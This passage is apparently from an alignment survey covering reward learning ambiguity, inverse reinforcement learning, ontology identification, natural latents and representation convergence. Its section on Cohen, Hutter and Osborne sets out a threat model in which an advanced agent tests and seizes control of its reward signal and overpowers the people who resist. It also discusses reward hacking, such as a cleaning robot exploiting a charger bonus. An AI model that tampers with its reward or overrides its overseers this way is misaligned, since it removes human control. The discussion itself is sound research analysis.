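| Total for the route through the kitchen | 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 |

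The rewards suggest that the first robot's goal is to deliver trays, while the second's is to enter the kitchen and avoid leaving it. Yet each route has the same total reward as before. In general, each potential along a route is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, except for the potential of the starting state. The totals for all routes from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

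The result does not depend on the building's layout. Suppose the kitchen door now jams shut behind the robot, trapping it there for ever. Under the original reward, the robot would earn nothing in the kitchen, so it should go straight to the dock for 2. Under the shaped reward, it would get 5 for entering and then 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5 for every step it stayed, which adds up to zero after discounting, so it should still go to the dock. An observer who recovers the shaped reward for every possible move, including unseen ones, can therefore use it safely in the new building, provided that the discount rate stays the same.

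### Which ambiguities matter only after a shift

An observer does not recover rewards for moves nobody has seen. Before the door jammed, nothing could stay in the kitchen, so the data contained no information about the reward for staying. Suppose the observer's learning program has learned the shaped values for the other moves and assigns zero to staying. Its reward function explains every trip the robot made. But with the door jammed, it gives 5 for going into the kitchen and 2 for going to the dock, so a planner that uses it goes in and never comes out, even if its world model is perfect and correctly marks the door as jammed.

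Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, systematically worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function. They treat a data source as a function that turns a reward function into observations. If two reward functions produce the same observations, they cannot be distinguished with any amount of data from that source. They also treat a use of the learned reward, such as computing a policy, as a function. An ambiguity is harmless for that use if all the indistinguishable reward functions give the same result.

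Besides potential shaping, the classification needs the idea of *redistribution*. If an action can lead to several outcomes, redistribution moves reward from one outcome to another and keeps the action's average reward the same. It also allows any reward at all for outcomes that cannot happen in the training environment. These are some of the results:

| What the learner observes, in unlimited quantity | What remains open |
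|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The choices of an agent that makes random errors of a known kind | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The exact total reward of every possible run | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| Noisy human comparisons between whole runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
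| Noisy human comparisons between fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible moves |

Noisy comparisons turn out to be more informative than perfect ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a rater who sees two fragments with total rewards *G*₁ and *G*₂ prefers the second with probability

exp(β*G*₂) / (exp(β*G*₁) + exp(β*G*₂)),

where β measures how reliable the rater is. With β = 1, a rater prefers the better fragment 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 99% of the time if it is 5, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. An infallible rater would choose the better fragment every time in both cases and reveal only the order. The order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who knows only that you rank a holiday above a day off, and a day off above a day at work, cannot tell whether you would swap the day off for a coin toss between the other two. The advantage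 of noisy raters does depend on knowing exactly what form their errors take.

As long as the environment stays fixed and the purpose is to compute a good policy, most of these ambiguities do no harm. That is a real point in favour of reward learning. Trouble comes when the learned reward is used elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution then leaves the reward almost unconstrained. Take an action that leads to outcome A or outcome B, each half the time, with an average reward of 2. Training data fix the average but not the split:

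| Reward for A | Reward for B | Average in training (50% A) | Average after a shift (90% A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 124.5 | −120.5 | 2 | 100 |

For any average in the new environment, some split produces it. The theorem proves this for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and it applies to any data source that gives only the average value of each action.

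This result concerns what the data rule out, and a sensible learner would not pick the last row. If we know that all rewards lie between 0 and 4, the average after the shift must lie between 0.4 and 3.6, but that range may still be too wide to decide between two actions. The result also holds only if rewards depend on how an action turns out, not just on the state and the action. Even so, the planner can learn from a causal model that A now happens 90% of the time, but not how good A is.

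### Watching the agent in many environments

Observing behaviour in a second environment can settle a split that the first leaves open. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity is a matter of units: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, changes no decision in any environment, just as pricing goods in cents instead of euros doesn't change what people buy. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer has not yet seen a situation in which two reward functions lead to different choices.

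Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. When the walls are moved, the agent's route shows that it does value *y*. In another maze, it goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11, which helps to show how much it values each square.

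An observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs few environments to work out how much an agent values each state. In the first stage, the observer lets the agent choose between staying in its current state and moving to another. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in each remaining state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The observer varies α to find the point at which the agent switches, which gives the value of that state. The observer can test all the remaining states at once. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough (10 to find the best state, 10 for the worst and 7 for the gambles).

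The method resembles the way Richens and colleagues extract transition probabilities from an agent's bets, but here the goal is the unknown.

Amin and Singh also ran simulations on 10-by-10 mazes, where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings.

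They concede that nobody can rearrange the world at will. The method also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which is false for people. To apply it to a trained AI, developers would have to assume that the AI plans well in all their test environments and does not treat them differently because they are tests. Without the assumption of optimal behaviour, there is a worse ambiguity that no number of environments can remove.

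### Wanting and planning

Someone who drinks tea every morning may like tea and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this ambiguity by describing a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is the reward function, and the *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, and *p*(*R*) = π, the policy we can observe. The paper assumes that the learner already knows the environment and the whole policy, so the learner can predict everything the person does.

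Their first theorem is almost trivial. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. An assistant that acts on a guess also cannot guarantee low regret. Whatever it does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

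Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help here, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Such a preference is usually enough to make results like this stop mattering. We might expect the same here, because a planner that ignores its input seems contrived and the true explanation seems likely to be shorter.

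The argument has two steps. Any pair (*p*, *R*) yields the policy if we simply run the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But once we have the policy, we can build some absurd pairs from it with very little extra code:

- The person has no preferences, and her planner produces this policy whatever she wants.
- The person values each act she performs for its own sake, and her planner picks whatever is most rewarding right now.
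- The person hates each act she performs, and her planner picks whatever is least rewarding right now.

All three are therefore close to the shortest explanations there are.

Suppose we rule these out too. A more troublesome rival remains, which is the true explanation with two minus signs in it. Let tea be worth 1 and coffee 0. A planner that maximises *R* picks tea. Under −*R*, tea is worth −1 and coffee 0, and a planner that *minimises* −*R* also picks tea. In symbols, Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so that

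(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The two programs differ only by the minus signs. They behave identically in every environment, including any maze Amin and Singh could build, because minimising −*R* is the same as maximising *R*. An assistant that accepts the first explanation brings tea, and one that accepts the second brings coffee. The wrong explanation does harm as soon as a competent assistant acts on it, even without a distribution shift.

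Some of this depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name and everything else is very long. The result holds for "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which operations like negation and picking the largest number are short to write, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. The true pair is also only conjectured to be *more* complex than the absurd ones, though the tie between *R* and −*R* does not depend on this conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail an account of human error needs. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

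### Assumptions about rationality and their price

People guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong. They also conclude that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. An AI that had them could learn a good deal from behaviour, but someone would have to supply them.

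The most common such assumption in machine learning is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and their errors are random. This rules out the minimiser of −*R*, but it gives wrong answers when errors are systematic. If the shopper who prefers lemonade picks up cola by mistake on 80% of his trips, the noisy model with β = 1 infers that cola is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more to him than lemonade. More receipts make the learner more certain of this wrong conclusion. Evans and colleagues, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that repeated mistakes mislead inference in this way. They tried to infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. This approach works for biases that someone has thought of and described correctly.

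The theorem covers behaviour, but an accurate enough world model would also include what happens inside a person's head. It might contain a signal that rises when she expects tea, and a mechanism that steers her towards whatever raises the signal. This would make the reading on which she likes tea much more natural than its minus-sign rival. The model would also contain people's judgements about one another, which they write down in great quantity. This evidence makes the rival less worrying than the theorem alone suggests, but it does not provide all the assumptions, because somebody still has to decide that the signal or the judgements count as what she wants. The choice is not always obvious, as a smoker's craving and her wish to quit may both have a place in the model. People's judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, and their reports about their own values can change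 with the order of the questions.

### Which link in the chain to value

So far the evidence has been someone else's behaviour, but most reinforcement learning uses a reward signal instead. This creates a different difficulty, because a correct causal model represents every step that leads to the reward, and each step is a possible goal. If a camera checks a cleaning robot's work, for example, a clean floor causes a picture of a clean floor, the picture causes a high score, and the learning algorithm receives the score as reward. These occur together in training, so the rewards fit "keep the floor clean", "keep the picture clean" and "keep the score high" equally well.

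Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would tend to take the end of the chain as its goal. They consider an agent that plans ahead in an unknown environment and treats reward as information about its goal. If we send it a large reward because we like something about the world, it may conclude that we liked sending the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward is sent every time. The robot can, however, test the hypothesis that the score tracks the floor by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. If the score goes up while the floor is dirty, that hypothesis is false.

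The paper needs six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to danger:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
- It understands what it can gain by learning more, and acts on that understanding.
- It does not start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that the distant outcome is what counts.
- A test that separates the hypotheses costs it little.
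- With enough actions available, it probably can intervene in its reward, since no theoretical argument rules this out.
- It is likely to beat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it.

Such an agent would take control of its reward and protect that control. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the predicted result as people losing a competition for resources like energy.

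The third assumption matters a lot for the question of goals because it denies that the agent has a built-in preference for the right link, which is what the designers would need to add. The assumption is open to doubt, since a learner might well find it more natural to care about floors than scores. But then the learner's biases would determine its goal, rather than the accuracy of its model.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attacks the argument earlier on. He denies that a trained agent normally treats reward as information about its goal at all. In the simplest *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's parameters θ directly, training changes θ after an action *a* in state *s* by

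η · *G* · ∇θ log πθ(*a* | *s*).

*G* is the reward that followed the action, η sets the size of the step, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Reward is a multiplier in this update, so the policy need not receive, predict or represent it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button each time an AI puts rubbish in the bin. Training strengthens whatever led the AI to do so, such as a tendency to grab rubbish that appears in the middle of its view. Later the AI learns, correctly, what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training hasn't strengthened the pursuit of button presses, and an AI that cares about rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about.

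Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that coincides with reward, in reply to the common objection that it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that care about many other things. Proofs show that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that maximises reward, but these proofs assume that the agent tries everything, including seizing the button, and no agent in the real world does that.

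Turner later added a note that the essay addresses policy gradient methods without a world model. Agents with a world model can have predicted reward as their target. PlaNet, for example, chooses plans by their predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a similar objection from the writer Gwern, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training can strengthen an existing tendency to pursue reward. The essay left that case open, and Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought.

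The disagreement is therefore largely about how the agent is designed. Cohen and colleagues have the better case for agents that consult predicted reward when they plan, and Turner has the better case for policies that reward has merely shaped. But Turner's account doesn't support the idea that the agent will acquire the *intended* goal. He expects it to pursue some aspect of what accompanied reward in the past, which could be red objects.

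Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often also reward earlier links in the chain, mixing what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot give it 1 for each clean room, which takes 20 steps, and 0.2 for each return to its charger, because a charged robot cleans more rooms. If stepping away from the charger and back takes 2 steps, the robot can earn 10 in 100 steps by doing just that, compared with about 5 by cleaning. Potential shaping would avoid this by taking the bonus back when the robot leaves the charger. But the designers would first have to recognise that charging is a means, and they couldn't learn that from the robot's causal model. The model shows that charging leads to clean rooms and that clean rooms lead to satisfied owners, but not which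 of these the designers want for its own sake.

As long as the camera works and the robot cannot reach it, a robot that aims for a high score will keep the floor as clean as one that aims for a clean floor. The two goals lead to different behaviour when dirt covers the lens, or when the robot gets an arm long enough to hold a photograph of a clean floor up to the camera. A robot with a poor world model might never discover that the photograph would raise its score, whereas one with an accurate model can predict this before trying it.

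## Whether the model's concepts match human ones

A designer who wants the cleaning robot to care about the floor, and not about the picture or the score, has to specify which part of the robot's world model represents the floor, a problem called ontology identification. This can be difficult because she thinks of the floor as clean or dirty, while the robot may have learned to describe it by its friction and reflected light, or by properties that nobody has a word for.

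### A machine that makes diamonds

The usual thought experiment is the *diamond maximiser*, an imaginary system that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The essay *ontology identification* uses diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a stricter version. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the system's score is the total time such atoms spend bound to exactly four others. The system has unlimited computing power and no rivals, so finding the diamonds in its world model is one of the few difficulties left.

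Finding human concepts inside a world model is still a serious problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and relies on those that have predicted well. If AIXI has a webcam, we know that a program's outputs are predictions of the webcam's signal, but we do not know what anything inside the program means. The program might contain a perfect simulation of every atom in the room, but we have no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in it. Asking for pictures of diamonds instead would fail as it did with pictures of clean floors, since AIXI could place pictures in front of the webcam.

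The essay then considers an easier version of the task, in which the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they restrict the agent to models made of atoms. Each atom in these models has a number for its type, with carbon as 6, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can now write the goal in one line, as a count of the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

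That goal depends on a universe of indivisible atoms, and experiments would soon show that real atoms have parts. An agent that could consider only atomic models would need a bizarre explanation for the results. It might conclude that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam, and try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. An agent that could learn the correct physics would avoid this mistake, but its more accurate model could be harder to match to the goal. If the model described only protons, neutrons and electrons, it would contain no objects of type 6, and the agent would count zero diamonds whatever it did.

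A chemist would reply that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons. The essay calls this redefinition *utility rebinding* and leaves a general formula for it as an open problem. Physics does not fully determine the redefinition. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight, and programmers who had never heard of neutrons left no instructions about whether it counts as carbon. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but its writers could specify this only because they already knew about neutrons.

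The problem can arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A system that stores a crystal as a repeating pattern rather than a list of atoms might make the same predictions faster but would have no 6s to count. However, a more accurate model may still contain familiar concepts. According to the essay, a realistic agent would probably work at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry.

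### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things that its new model of the world does not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The goal is a utility function *U* that gives a number to each state of the old model, *O*₀. De Blanc looks for a translation φ from states of the new model, *O*₁, to states of *O*₀, so that the agent can value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). Where one new state could correspond to several old ones, φ gives each a probability, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

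To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second translation in the other direction and adjusts both until the two models correspond as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, taking a step there and translating back should give the same result as taking the step in the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

De Blanc's example is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells but turns out to have five. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The second column below gives the translation his search found, rounded, and the third gives the resulting values. The last column adds an invented case in which the goal is to stand in the third cell from the left.

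| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right-hand end, as expected. The agent in the last column goes to cell 4. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right, so nobody had to specify which description mattered. In the new corridor, the descriptions refer to different cells, and the method selects the second from the right. If the designers had meant the third from the left, the agent would go to the wrong cell even though its model of the corridor was correct.

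De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges it is computationally infeasible for large ontologies. It also needs a complete list of the states in both models, and nobody can write one down for the model in a person's head.

### The pointers problem

When a person has the goal and an AI has the better model, the goal must be translated from the person's model into the AI's. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher Wentworth asks which variables in the world or in an AI's model, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model that she cares about.

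People mostly care about things they infer and do not directly observe. A woman may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, although she will never find out whether he is. Merely believing that he is happy would not give her what she wants. Her values therefore depend on hidden variables in her model of the world.

An AI that learns from people's reactions can easily miss this. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. People notice only if the pictures include a news report about mass graves, so the AI learns that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

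Some hidden variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. A man who wants the ghosts in his house to be happy has a variable for their happiness, but an accurate model of the house contains no ghosts. The concept of a tree, by contrast, picks out a real pattern, because examining one tree tells you a good deal about the next. Even an alien that modelled the world very differently would have a reason to notice that pattern.

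An AI built to help people can plan with a person's own model of the world, but then it inherits her mistakes. If it uses its own, better model instead, the things she values may not be defined there. Steinhardt warned about mis-specification in the AI's model, which engineers might improve, whereas Wentworth's warning concerns the human model, which they have to take as it is.

A human concept may also have several reasonable matches in the model. For example, a man's desire to go to the gym is not a particular arrangement of his atoms. As the online essay *The AI is the model* points out, an AI can find this desire only by describing him and his surroundings at some level of abstraction, and there is no single correct level.

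People cope with changes in their own ontologies. A man who stops believing there are ghosts in his house may decide that he had really cared about the memory of his dead relatives. An AI could try to learn how people make such revisions and which ones they approve of on reflection. Its designers would then be relying on people's attitudes to match human concepts to the model's, because an accurate model of the house would not do this.

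### Twenty bits

If the right variable exists, picking it out takes little information. The essay on ontology identification describes a fortunate hypothetical case in which the AI's model comes with a list of categories that programmers know how to read, and diamond is category number 803,844. Suppose the list has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so 20 answers, or 20 *bits*, are enough to choose one, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text take up.

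It is difficult to convey all 20 bits reliably. A programmer cannot say whether the right category is in the first half of the list unless she already knows where it is. She would normally show the system labelled examples, but an example distinguishes two categories only if it belongs to one and not the other. Suppose that 64 of the categories, including the right one, classify every case that people can check in the same way. Examples of such cases can narrow the million candidates to these 64, which provides 14 of the 20 bits, but adding more of them cannot provide the other 6. One of the 63 wrong categories could represent what people would believe after looking at the camera images, which is known as the *human simulator*.

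The 20-bit figure also assumes that diamond has a category of its own. If diamond is instead a combination of three categories, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of three, so choosing one takes about 57 bits, plus a description of how the three combine. That is still very little information. But if the concept is spread across thousands of categories in no simple pattern, even describing it may take many bits.

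Children solve a similar problem when they learn words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, and conclude that they must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. This works because the baby and the adult teaching the word consider similar meanings. The meanings an AI considers might be less similar to ours.

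### An argument against automatic matching

Flint, another alignment researcher, considers whether a program could match concepts automatically after seeing a limited set of labelled cases. In one example, a vault has a diamond in it. A *predictor* predicts what the vault's sensors will show if the vault carries out a certain plan. A *reporter* then uses the predictor's internal computations to answer the question "is the diamond in the vault?" People label only easy cases, such as plans that use one of the vault's mechanisms.

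Flint requires that an automatic method's reporter never answer yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. The reporter must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

A method that meets both requirements can extend its own training data. Since every yes is correct, the new yes can serve as a label and join the easy set. The developers can then train another predictor and apply the method again, and the next reporter has to go further still. The process needs predictors whose computations contain the answer to at least one more case in some simple form. If developers can always find one, the process has no stopping point short of answering every case correctly. A few labels on simple cases would have produced a perfect judge of all cases, including ones that nobody understands. (Flint has not proved that the process would actually get that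 far.)

Flint finds this implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what we want the concept for. Suppose a robot surgeon rebuilds a dog as its own mirror image. The organs look healthy, but the dog's molecules now have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth, and it starves. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. To judge whether the dog is healthy, a system would have to know that mirroring matters for dogs, although moving or rotating them does not. Flint sees no way for it to learn this without knowing what we value about dogs, and the labels covered only simple matters of fact. A system that stops extrapolating before it goes too far has the same problem, because where it should stop also depends on our values.

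Commenters raised several objections, one of which is that the reporter does not have to answer every question. If a plan takes the diamond apart and puts it back together, the reporter can flag the case as ambiguous. A planner can then choose a plan that leaves the diamond clearly in the vault.

Another objection is that the argument shifts from questions that have objective answers to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. If such cases count from the beginning, we already have reason to doubt that developers could always find a suitable predictor, and the strange conclusion should not surprise us. If they do not count, a perfect judge of the remaining cases is less strange, because it would tell us where the diamond is without having to decide whether a diamond ground to dust is still a diamond.

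A third commenter suggested that the process might settle on a limited set of cases that are clearly not too far from the examples. This set could still be very useful because it could include many cases with an unambiguous answer that people cannot see.

These objections seem to defeat the claim that automatic identification is impossible, which Flint admits is not proved. They do not explain how a system could recognise ambiguity in a case like the mirrored dog, where everything its labellers can check looks normal. The requirement that the reporter never wrongly answers yes is also very strict. Flint suspects that a much weaker guarantee would be enough, but errors would then enter the training data and could accumulate with each round. The argument is most convincing as a reason to doubt promises of perfect safety on unfamiliar cases from labels on familiar ones. It does not rule out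 people studying a particular model and identifying its concepts by hand.

### When a translation must exist

Many researchers who are optimistic about ontology identification rely on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that a wide variety of minds will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the world they share. If it is true, an accurate model is likely to contain something close to our concept of a tree.

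Wentworth and Lorell prove a related result. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. In one of their examples, the two parts are separate regions of a gas in a closed container. Alice's hidden variable is the temperature. It satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, measuring one region tells you nothing more about the other.
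- **Redundancy:** you can work out the temperature from either region alone.

A hidden variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature approximately meets them, as long as the regions are not too close together. Bob may use any hidden variable that satisfies mediation. The theorem shows that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

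The proof is short. Bob's variable accounts for every connection between the two regions, so whatever they have in common must pass through it. Each region alone reveals the temperature, so Bob's variable must determine the temperature. For the other direction, suppose Bob uses the complete state of the first region as his hidden variable. This satisfies mediation, because once you know the first region, measuring it again tells you nothing new about the second. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if the first region alone is enough to work out her variable. Bob could have used the second region instead, so it must also be enough to work out her variable.

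The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the winner), and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always have the same winner unless the coin is almost fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias is left with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

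This is progress on the problem of the two ontologies, because it shows that some concepts must carry over from one to the other. It may even help with diamonds, because atomic chemistry and nuclear physics agree about most chemical reactions, so a natural latent of those reactions would carry over between them. But they disagree about radioactivity, which is one of the few respects in which carbon-14 clearly differs from ordinary carbon.

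But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and natural latents do not always exist. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Suppose Bob's model records the position and speed of every molecule in the first region. Those records determine the temperature, but Bob may have no variable for it, and Alice still has to find out how to calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard.

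Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal arguments for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the theorem does not prove. A natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the two parts, so it would suit a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals separately, so it would suit a system that must not depend on any single observation.

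### Whether networks converge

Researchers can check for convergence by comparing trained neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues measured whether different networks place the same items close together, and took the growing agreement as a sign that the networks' representations were approaching the structure of the world.

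Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of this agreement came from how researchers measured it. A network represents each item as a list of numbers. When the lists are long compared with the number of items, many measures give a positive similarity score even to unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers from two networks and report the best match, whose score rises by chance as the number of layers grows. More capable networks usually have longer lists and more layers, so they would score as more alike even if their representations were no more similar.

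To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison on shuffled data and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. If networks converge as they improve, similarity should rise with the capability of the language model:

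| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The overall pattern of similarities between items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which ten items are nearest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The networks are increasingly alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation. The result is encouraging for anyone looking for common categories, since networks that put dogs near other dogs probably have something like our concept of a dog. It is less helpful for working out how far that concept extends.

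Later work has not settled what the result means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures in the table differ in what they compare and in whether they look at small or large scales. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies disagree because they use different criteria for alignment. They conclude that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. That weakens the inference from networks to people. If two networks agree partly because they were trained similarly, a human brain with a very different history might not share their concepts.

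There is also no consensus on what the networks are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). Most comparisons involve networks for images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for world models that predict the results of actions, which matter most here.

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show what their internal states refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might mean "horse", with the cow as an error, or it might mean "horse or cow on a dark night", with no error. Finding the same state in a second network would not show which interpretation is right.

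### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

The hope for shared concepts also assumes that good predictions come from the structure we expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network, which had 109 million parameters, explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems, and it could generate long orbits accurately.

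Newton's mechanics explains these orbits with a few quantities. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned this structure should be able to learn to predict the force after a little extra training, because force is a simple function of quantities it already uses.

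Vafa and colleagues gave the network examples of forces and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

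A small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the test may have been unfair if the network could not learn that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two observations from each test system in the extra training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but it did no better, and the force it implied fell off exponentially with distance.

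Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The network seemed to represent just enough of the board to predict which moves were legal next.

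A search for "force" in the orbit network would therefore fail, even though the network's predictions were almost perfect. A search could also find something the network does not use. Researchers often look for concepts with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a quantity from a network's internal states. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may read several different descriptions of the world from the same states, and that it cannot show which of them the network uses.

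These results do not contradict the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which apply to agents that can achieve many goals or adapt to many changes. The orbit network had one narrow task, which it could do without a model that worked for other tasks. A system trained on a wider range of tasks might have to learn something closer to Newton's laws. The test can detect only the structures that researchers think of, and it does not show exactly what the network learned instead. Still, it shows that accurate predictions in one area are weak evidence that a system has the concepts a scientist would use there.

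### From temperature to values

The best evidence that models and humans share concepts concerns things like temperature, dice and the contents of photographs. Designers also need models to share human concepts such as safety, health and fairness, and there are reasons to expect less convergence on these.

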